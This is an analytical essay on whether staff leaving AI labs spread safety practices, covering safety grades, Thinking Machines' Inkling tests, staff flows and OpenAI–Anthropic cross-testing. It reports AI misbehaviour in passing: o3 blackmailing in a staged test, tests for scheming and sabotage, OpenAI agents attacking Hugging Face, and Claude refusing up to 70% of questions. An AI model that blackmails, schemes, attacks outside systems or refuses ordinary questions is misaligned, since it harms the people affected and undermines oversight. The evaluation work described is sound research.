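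| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C− | F | F |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and lobbying | B+ | B− | B− | D | D− |
| Overall score | | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Meta scored 1.32, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored between 0.47 and 0.88. The index mainly covers companies that have released some of the most capable models, so it does not include Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence or any of the newer breakaway labs.

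### One breakaway lab above its parent and two below

Labs founded by people who had left other labs ranked first, seventh and last. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, where its founders had worked. xAI, whose founding team came from OpenAI's board and several other labs, scored far lower than OpenAI. Mistral's founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, and their company scored lower than either. Three labs are too few for statistical analysis, but they are enough to rule out the simplest version of the carrier hypothesis, that people who have worked at a fairly careful lab reproduce its habits wherever they go.

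xAI and Mistral both started before September 2023, when Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, so their founders had no such policy to bring with them. This is only a partial excuse, because they have had more than three years since then to copy one.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, slightly less than the difference between a C+ and a B−. More than a third of that lead comes from governance, if we convert the letters in the table back into numbers. They are the only two of the nine companies to have published whistleblowing policies, but reviewers found that OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy. Both companies got a C+ for risk assessment, though OpenAI is narrowly ahead because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. If a breakaway lab and its parent test their models about equally well, they could have learned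 from each other or from the same outside specialists.

Reviewers also faulted Anthropic for not having its safety tests independently audited. One of them judged that its retreat from the promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If a careful lab can lead rivals to adopt a practice, it can presumably also lead them to drop one. But the reviewer has the order of events wrong, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their own promises conditional on competitors about a year before Anthropic abandoned its unilateral one.

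The labs have become more alike on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. xAI, by contrast, has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Reviewers nonetheless criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Asked about the company's possible role in such a strike, Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

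### What the grades miss

The reviewers relied mostly on what companies chose to publish and had to assume that official reports were true. They could not assess how well a company protects its models' parameters from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. If two labs behave identically, the one that publishes more about its practices will get the better grade. Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so some of their low marks may reflect missing information rather than poor safety practices. Even so, a lab that will not describe its precautions is unlikely to spread them to other labs.

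The institute also has its own interests. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute, and Elon Musk was one of its first large donors. The institute chose the indicators and the evidence that the independent panel saw. Donations evidently did not secure good grades, since the panel gave Musk's company an F.

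The index acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture. If departing researchers take anything with them that rivals cannot copy from documents, it would be this culture. Evidence about it comes mainly from people who know the staff. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that talking to Anthropic's technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other labs, with "a much greater sense of understanding and responsibility". He has also met employees there who expect to muddle through because they are better at running things than their competitors. He considers OpenAI's problems deeper. He cites David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, the kind of document on which the index bases its grades. Robinson resigned in the autumn, arguing that the industry needed to talk about culture as well as rules. He did not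 think good documents had made the company careful enough.

OpenAI has also changed its practices since the reviewers graded it. They had complained that outside testers finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using a model widely for some time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of use, including use by employees. OpenAI also says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. It attributes these changes to the attack by its agents on the software company Hugging Face in July. That accident seems to have changed OpenAI's practices more in four months than any example set by Anthropic had.

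### xAI and Mistral

xAI has a frontier safety policy, called the Risk Management Framework, which is on METR's list of published policies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found some of its thresholds useful. But the policy does not say who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A test could therefore show that a model was dangerous without anyone at the company having a duty to act. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

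They also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no test results on whether its models could automate AI research. The company's F for current harms reflects reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material in bulk and to undress people, including minors, in photographs. Preventing this does not require a theory of superintelligence. xAI has become worse at the work the index measures since the winter of 2025, when its overall grade was a D, while several competitors have published fuller policies.

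Critics have also claimed that xAI omitted disclosures required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model and to say how far outsiders took part in them. The claim is only an accusation, but the gaps the reviewers found in xAI's testing make it more plausible.

Mistral has published no frontier safety policy. It got some credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, although one reviewer dismissed such signatures as generic. The code requires companies with the most powerful models to write a safety framework, but they have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral may have internal procedures, then, that only the company and the European authorities have seen. According to the index, its leaders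 consistently play down the risks of frontier AI in public and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral's models also did badly on standard safety benchmarks, which anyone can run without the company's cooperation.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling with open weights on 15 July 2026. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this, so it has to take its precautions before release.

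*A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that Thinking Machines' decision depended mainly on whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, a question the company tried to answer in several ways.

1. Its own staff tested what Inkling knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether it could apply the knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested its response to harmful requests, both in conversation and when it was using tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound, to see whether the model could tell them apart.
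2. Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.
3. The company trained variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them, then ran its tests for dangerous abilities again. Anyone with the weights can do the same, so a model's refusals are no lasting protection.

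The testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. The variants that did not refuse requests were no more helpful with weapons or cyberattacks than comparable open models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

The third test is the most informative, because it estimates the capabilities a determined misuser would have. But the company published its conclusions about weapons and cyberattacks without the scores behind them. It also didn't say how long the outside testers worked or whether it paid them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores only for general safety benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which checks how models handle dangerous requests and similar-looking harmless ones, Inkling scored 78 per cent on the dangerous requests and 96 per cent on the harmless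 ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96 and 55 per cent, so it was stricter with dangerous requests but far worse at helping with harmless ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another open model, scored only 36 per cent on the dangerous requests.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs, and that the accompanying document on training data contained almost nothing of interest. A short card gives other labs less to copy and outsiders less to check, though it does not prove that the testing was poor.

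Another weakness of the standard that Thinking Machines applied is that small increases in danger can add up. Suppose ten labs in turn each release an open model that is 5 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Each lab can truthfully call its addition small, yet the tenth model is 63 per cent more dangerous than the one at the start. Similar reasoning underlies the exceptions in frontier safety policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has already done so. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

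The company also plans to publish a more detailed framework covering tests, conditions for access and "stop conditions", which are findings that would halt a release. No such framework seems to have appeared by late November. The company's Model Acceptable Use Policy sets rules for people who use the weights, but does not commit the company to anything if a test goes badly. Its founder, Mira Murati, has asked for more restraint on companies like hers. In June, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reported her argument that AI has too few structural checks. A published stop condition is a check she could introduce without waiting for anyone else.

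The company's next model release gives some idea of how the approach works in practice. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model was available through Tinker, the company's service for customising models, but that the company would hold back the weights until outside testers had finished. This is a real precaution, since the company can still cut off a Tinker user. But in the same announcement, the company said it intended to release the weights the following week, so it had a date in mind before it had the results. This resembles the earlier habit at OpenAI and Google of planning the launch first and fitting the tests in before it.

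### Where the methods came from

Thinking Machines is unusually open about what it has borrowed from other groups. It credits OpenAI with the framework for testing models whose refusals have been trained away. It credits its interest in data filtering to Anthropic, the open-source research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Data filtering means removing documents about, say, dangerous biology before training, so that the model never learns the material. This is especially important for open models, because users can strip out refusals fairly easily but have to work harder to put back missing knowledge. In early experiments, filtering reduced dangerous abilities without harming other abilities. Thinking Machines calls the method an open research question, since a capable model might work out what the filter removed.

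The company also proposes to release powerful models in stages, starting with people who defend computer systems. It cites the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. A younger breakaway lab has openly adopted an older one's idea, and we are unlikely to find a clearer case of a practice spreading.

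The founders probably did not carry these methods with them, however. OpenAI researchers published their study of fine-tuned open models in 2025, after Murati and most of her co-founders had left the company, and Project Glasswing dates from 2026. Thinking Machines could have read about both, as could Mistral or any other lab. Its founders may instead have brought from OpenAI the expectation that a serious lab does such tests, and connections to people who know how to do them.

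Capabilities spread through the same open channels. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training Inkling. The company will now help others study its own models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for projects such as training models to improve more at defending software than at attacking it. The credits cost the company less than cash and bring people to its product, but researchers who publish their results would spread safety methods well beyond its customers.

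### Safe Superintelligence and the limits of secrecy

Safe Superintelligence has published little more than its founding statement and short notices about funding and management. It has released no model, system card or frontier safety policy. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* describes near-total secrecy about the design, training and completion date of the company's system.

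Investors have still backed the company. On 27 July 2026 the company and the chip maker Nvidia announced a long-term partnership, in which Nvidia invested $5 billion and promised access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform. Singh reports that this brought the company's total funding to $8 billion. Xataka infers that Nvidia must be reasonably certain the research is making progress. That is possible, but Nvidia also makes money when AI labs buy chips, so it can afford to back several that fail. The deal also weakens the company's claim to be free of commercial pressure, because its largest known investor now supplies its computing power and sells to its competitors.

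Sutskever left OpenAI to escape the pressures that come with products, but within 18 months he had softened his plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now gave more weight to releasing AI gradually, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. He also thought that people needed to see powerful AI to understand it, and that engineers had made things like aircraft safer largely by using them and correcting what went wrong. OpenAI has for years given much the same argument as a main reason for releasing its own products.

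Globes reported that in late August an investor expected the company to release its first model by about the end of that month. No release seems to have followed. The company may have decided that the model was unsafe, the model may have been late, or the investor may have been wrong. The company has not explained, so outsiders cannot tell which.

Secrecy also blocks most of the ways a lab could influence others. Suppose Safe Superintelligence has invented an excellent test for deceptive behaviour and runs it every week. Without a description of the test, competitors cannot copy it, regulators cannot cite it as proof that such testing is feasible, and customers will not ask other labs why they don't use it. The method could still spread if employees left for other labs, or if the company shared it privately with a government or a rival. Whether or not the method spreads, the company's fundraising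 adds to racing pressure.

The one advantage of secrecy is that if Safe Superintelligence makes a major discovery and keeps it private, the discovery won't speed up the rest of the field the way the published scaling laws did. A lab that publishes nothing doesn't spread its precautions or its capabilities, so its effect on safety depends almost entirely on what it eventually builds.

### The newest labs

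Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case, but many younger labs disclose little. Singh noted that only slightly more than half of the 29 new labs The Economist counted had published any code, often as part of a research demonstration. The table lists some of the better-known labs that departing researchers founded in 2025 and 2026.

| Lab | Where founders came from | Main aim | Published frontier safety policy |
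|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Mostly OpenAI | Models that people can customise | Not yet; an outline and a promise of more detail |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI scientists for physics and chemistry | None known |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google | AI that helps people work together | None known |
| AMI Labs | Meta | AI that understands the physical world | None known |
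| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | Superintelligence that learns from its own experience | None known |
| Discovery Loop | Google | AI that automates research | None known |

Anthropic took more than two years to publish its first safety policy, and a lab that has not built a powerful model has little to test, so the newer labs' lack of published policies is only limited evidence against them. But Anthropic had to help invent the format, whereas a lab founded in 2026 can adapt any of a dozen published examples. Two of these labs also have aims that call for early precautions. Discovery Loop already runs automated experiments to improve its own models, and AI that speeds up AI research is one of the main dangers covered by existing frontier safety policies. Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build superintelligence. Founders who had absorbed Google DeepMind's practices would be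 expected to say at what point they would stop, and these founders have not yet done so.

### Why the labs differ so much

What founders say about AI risk is a weak guide to how their companies will behave. It matches the grades for Anthropic, whose founders made safety their main purpose and which came first, and for Mistral, whose leaders doubt the risk and which came last. But Musk has warned about dangerous AI for over a decade, and his lab still got a failing grade. Hiring safety specialists and giving them the authority to delay a release may matter more.

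Another possibility is that labs become careful as they approach the frontier. The three companies with the highest grades also make some of the strongest models, so they have more dangerous abilities to look for and more money to hire people to do it. Labs further behind can argue, as Thinking Machines did, that their models add little to the risk. Thinking Machines also has less reason to catch up quickly, since Axios reports that it is concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

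The business model also affects the grades more directly. A company that sells open models for customers to run themselves cannot monitor how customers use them, and it will do badly on the index's indicator for preventing users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all release open weights, and all scored below 1. Their low scores partly reflect a real difference in risk, and partly result from judging open models by precautions that are possible only with closed ones.

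Anthropic and xAI both mainly sell access to closed models, have raised enormous sums and must comply with SB 53, yet they score two points apart. Neither the business model nor the law can explain much of that gap, and xAI is close enough to the frontier that distance from the frontier can't explain it either. The most likely remaining cause is what the people in charge wanted and whom they hired.

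Mistral and Thinking Machines are also fairly similar. Both release open weights, and neither leads the field. In a ten-hour test of programming for AI chips, run by Thinking Machines, Mistral Large 4 solved about 50 of 69 tasks, Inkling 2 Small about 54, and GPT-6 Astra 63. But Thinking Machines brought in four outside testers and described what they had looked for, while Mistral got an F for risk assessment. Mistral's founders left their employers in 2023, before frontier safety policies existed, whereas most of Murati's team left OpenAI after it had adopted one. This is the best evidence in the comparison that departing researchers take some safety practices with them, and that what they take depends on when they leave. The evidence is still weak, because Thinking Machines described its own work, and the reviewers who graded Mistral might have graded Thinking Machines harshly too for withholding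 its scores.

Law explains less of the difference between the labs than one might expect. Mistral came last even though it is subject to the EU's AI Act, the strictest of the current laws. Legal deadlines seem to have prompted companies, including xAI, to publish fuller policies in 2026, but a company can also meet such a duty with a vague policy.

The rules that apply to younger labs depend on the size of their models and businesses. Inkling has 41 billion parameters active at a time, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) says that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and other data. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and so requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. Inkling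 is probably just over that threshold, which may be one reason for the testing. Several headings in its model card also closely resemble those in the documentation form of the EU's code of practice. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence could therefore train the most powerful model in the world in California and, as long as it sold nothing, would not have to publish a safety framework under that law.

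## What the movement of staff shows

A safety researcher who moves from one lab to another does not change the number of safety researchers in the industry. A breakaway lab increases that number only if its parent replaces the people it lost, or if the new lab trains people who would otherwise have worked on something else. OpenAI has been losing and replacing senior safety staff since 2020, so it is the best place to look for either effect.

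### What OpenAI lost and what it rebuilt

Besides the Amodeis, the group that founded Anthropic included Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Chris Olah, who led its research on *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a neural network). Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, also joined, as did researchers who had worked on the scaling laws. OpenAI lost leaders in safety, policy and interpretability along with some of its best builders of large models, so the new lab could work on both safety and large models from the start.

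OpenAI's official alignment team had seven members at the end of 2020. In 2022, four still worked at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who led the team, left to start his own organization. Some observers of the split think the count is misleading, because many employees who cared about safety had engineering jobs, and some gave up on doing safety work at OpenAI after Dario Amodei left. A few of those went to Redwood Research, a non-profit.

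OpenAI filled part of the gap by hiring from DeepMind, which lost staff as a result. Jan Leike came from there to take over the alignment team in 2021, and Richard Ngo came to join the policy team. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a *Superalignment* team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

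On paper this was a more ambitious safety programme than the one OpenAI had in 2020. But the company never supplied the promised resources, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, with Leike complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it.

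OpenAI fairly quickly replaced the safety experts it lost when Anthropic was founded, but it then failed to keep the replacements, which suggests that its own priorities did more lasting damage than the first departures. Anthropic did make it easier for the replacements to leave, since one of them, Leike, could continue much the same research there.

The turnover has continued. Lilian Weng was OpenAI's head of safety systems until 2024. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving by July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed safety under a research leader. The change may give safety staff more say in how OpenAI trains its models. It also makes one executive responsible for both research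 and checking it. This is a weaker arrangement than the one the nuclear advisory group wanted, in which an internal safety unit reports to senior management.

### Where individuals went

| Person | Moves | Work before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Alignment research at both |
| John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024; to Thinking Machines, 2025 | Training and alignment, then chief scientist |
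| Lilian Weng | OpenAI to Thinking Machines; reportedly back to OpenAI, 2026 | Safety systems, then co-founder, then AI that improves AI |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI to Thinking Machines; back to OpenAI, 2026 | Research executive, then chief technology officer |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines to Meta, 2025 | Co-founder, then AI researcher |
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence to Meta, 2025 | Chief executive, then Meta executive |
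| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2026 | Rules for model behaviour, then alignment |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI, 2026 | Safety team, then head of preparedness |

Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, a small tally of moves that made the news between January 2025 and August 2026, lists six researchers leaving the company, four of them for OpenAI. Staff can evidently spend a short time at a breakaway lab before returning to its parent, and they take back anything they learned there.

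Weng's return also shows that people with safety expertise can leave safety work. The job she reportedly took at OpenAI concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A former head of safety systems might do that job more carefully than someone else, but its purpose is to make AI more capable.

### Did any practice move with a person?

To show that someone carried a practice to a new lab, we would want evidence that the old lab had it, that the new lab lacked it until that person arrived, and that the new lab's staff had not just read about it.

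Leike looks like a researcher who took his safety work from one lab to another. When he joined Anthropic, he announced that his team would work on *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check, and on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure how much of its ability the strong model retains. The weak model stands in for the human supervisors of a future system. Leike's team at OpenAI had published this method in December 2023, and Lazzaro thought his new role sounded almost identical to his old one.

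But Anthropic had been publishing on scalable oversight since 2022, and anyone could read the weak-to-strong paper. A research agenda is also not the same as a safety practice, such as a test that a model must pass before release. And because OpenAI had just disbanded the team, the work mostly moved from one lab to another instead of being done at both.

Olah's case is stronger. He had studied interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and Anthropic built a large team around him. OpenAI later developed its own group, and in 2024 the two labs published similar methods for finding concepts inside Claude and GPT-4 about two weeks apart. The speciality had spread from one lab to another, as the carrier hypothesis requires. But Olah's group published so much that OpenAI could have learned from its papers.

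In early 2026, safety staff moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness, joined Anthropic, where she reports to Leike (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). A few weeks later, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparedness work, a job it had advertised at up to $555,000 in base pay (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro may have contributed to OpenAI's stricter reviews of internal use, though the company attributes those to the attack on Hugging Face.

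### Retention and flows between labs

The best-known figures on the wider workforce come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that promotes its talent tracking as a service to the companies it backs. The other main set comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported Zeki's findings in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

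| Lab | Employees still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire's percentages cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and sometimes forget to update. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind would amount to only four people in a group of 200 employees. Early Anthropic staff also held shares that were rising fast in value, which gave them a good reason to stay whatever they thought about safety. A few months later, in *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), SignalFire looked at engineers across the technology industry and named Google, Netflix,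 Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retention.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. It did not publish the number of moves. If it compared total moves in each direction, part of the imbalance comes from the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and all of them were equally likely to switch, three would join Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, even if nobody preferred either company.

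Zeki's ratios have a similar problem, because a lab that is growing quickly will hire many people for each one it loses. We can roughly correct for this using Zeki's figures for the annual growth of research and engineering staff, which are 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people during the year for every 100 it had in January, and OpenAI lost about 21. Growth therefore explains some of the difference between the two labs' ratios, but not most of it.

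Neither set of figures separates safety researchers from everyone else, and people join Anthropic for many reasons. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went there. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of better pay elsewhere, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei worries that new recruits are coming for the money and not the mission.

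He has reason to, given how fast the company is growing. After two years of growth at 152 per cent a year, fewer than one in six of its researchers and engineers would have been there at the start. Founders may pass on their habits, as Phillips found in law firms, but at that rate most people will learn them from someone who joined only the year before.

### Critics who leave and critics who might

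On a pessimistic reading, departures remove a lab's internal critics and gather them in one place, where they mostly agree with each other. The original lab then has fewer people who will object to a launch, and those who stay have fewer allies. OpenAI's repeated loss of safety leaders fits this reading. The same would be true of Anthropic if people like Jacob Coxon kept resigning.

A more hopeful reading is that a lab treats its safety staff better when they have somewhere else to go, and there are some signs of this. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee 11 days after Leike's public criticism, although Altman sat on it for the first few months. The salary for the preparedness job suggests that OpenAI has to compete for safety staff. Amodei describes the same pressure coming from applicants whom rival companies failed to hire, and who made those companies more interested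 in Anthropic's practices.

In the largest threat of departure so far, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman, whom the board had dismissed in November 2023. He was back within days. The employees were not demanding stricter safety, and some of the directors had doubted Altman's honesty with them, including about safety procedures. Employees can discipline a lab by threatening to leave, but they will push it towards caution only if enough of them want caution, and many of the OpenAI employees who did had left three years earlier.

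If the hopeful view is right, former colleagues should also form links between rival labs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested this in an unusually practical way in 2025.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Both used the ordinary developer interface and relaxed some filters that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results, then published two reports on the same day in August.

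Anthropic mostly used an automated auditor, a version of Claude it had trained not to refuse requests. The auditor simulated a user, and sometimes a whole computer system, in long conversations (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI (2025) ran tests it had developed for its own models, including one in which a user tries to trick the model into revealing a secret password.

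| What the tests looked for | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with serious misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, bombs or planning attacks; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattery and agreement with delusions | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified set-up |
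| Obeying the developer over the user | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resistance to tricks that defeat safeguards | OpenAI | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Made-up facts | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Each company published findings favourable to its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at following a developer's instructions. Companies seeking only publicity would probably not have published these results. The comparisons are rough, though, because Anthropic's tools suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them in about 6 per cent of transcripts.

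The effects of the exercise are harder to determine. Both companies said it had helped them improve their tests, and Anthropic released some of its materials for others to use. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had launched that model before the reports came out.

Personal ties may have helped. Bowman and colleagues thanked three OpenAI employees for arranging the exercise, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked there with the future founders of Anthropic. They also thanked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent testing group, which suggests that personal ties were not enough. The good relations between the safety teams did not extend to the rest of the business. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*,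 Anthropic soon cut off OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use. Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

No second round seems to have followed. Anthropic had warned that such exercises take a lot of organising and would remain a small part of its testing. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays a report by The Information, says that in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan writes for an investment site and relied on a podcast's summary, so this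 is uncertain.

Ehsan suggests two reasons lawyers might object. A tester can use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper imitation of it. And if a lab releases a model after a competitor has warned it in writing of a danger, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. The agreement would have done little anyway to solve the problem Fudenberg and Koh identified, in which a lab builds a lead with models it keeps to itself.

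OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But when OpenAI opened its internal systems to outsiders in November, it chose four independent organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and some unreleased models, far more than Anthropic would have seen. One of the four is METR, which grew out of a group that former OpenAI researchers started. Former colleagues can evidently gain access to a lab's systems to check its work, probably more easily if they have not founded a competitor.

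### What the leavers might have achieved by staying

Staff data show where people went, but not which arguments they would have won by staying. Counts of departures also miss the influence of employees who stay, such as one who quietly persuades a manager to delay a launch. People who leave may not be free to explain why. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees sign strict agreements not to criticise it, so their silence does not mean they were content.

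Leike's three years at OpenAI are probably the closest thing to evidence about what safety researchers can achieve by staying at a lab. He had a senior post, a co-founder as his partner and a public promise of computing power, and he still did not get what he needed. The Amodeis might have fared no better if they had stayed. But many of Leike's natural allies had already left the company when he was making his case. If Dario Amodei had still been in charge of research, Leike might have got the computing power, or Amodei might have wanted it to train a larger model.

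## What releases, capability scores and money show about competition

Founders of breakaway labs may speed up the industry they hoped to make more careful. Anthropic could have done this directly, by releasing stronger models than anyone else had, or indirectly, by making rivals hurry or drawing more money into the field. Published scores give a fair estimate of the direct effect. The indirect effect could be much larger, and the best-known evidence for it comes from an episode in 2022 in which Anthropic released nothing.

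### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Dario Amodei later told Time that keeping the first Claude for research in 2022 was probably the right choice, though not a clear-cut one. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became the best-known AI product in the world within weeks.

Anthropic says it held Claude back because it did not want to speed up the field. Its April 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless chat assistant supports part of this claim, since it shows that the company had such an assistant seven months before ChatGPT was released. The paper does not show why the company kept the assistant private. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was a small company without the staff or servers to support millions of users.

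The claim that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT rests on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release early that year. It said that in mid-November 2022, managers told staff to put out a chatbot based on an older model in about two weeks, partly because they feared that a rival would release one first. The Atlantic named the rival a year later, reporting that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Karen Hao co-wrote that article, so the similar account in her book is not independent confirmation. OpenAI researchers who spoke on the record described ChatGPT as a research preview meant to collect feedback, and said its popularity surprised them. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have wanted both to collect feedback and to release first.

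Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that treated Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal of restraint and criticised the release of ChatGPT for encouraging others to cut corners. Altman complained to her about it a few weeks before the board dismissed him. If The Atlantic was right, though, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the harm, because a rumour about the unreleased Claude was enough to prompt OpenAI to release ChatGPT.

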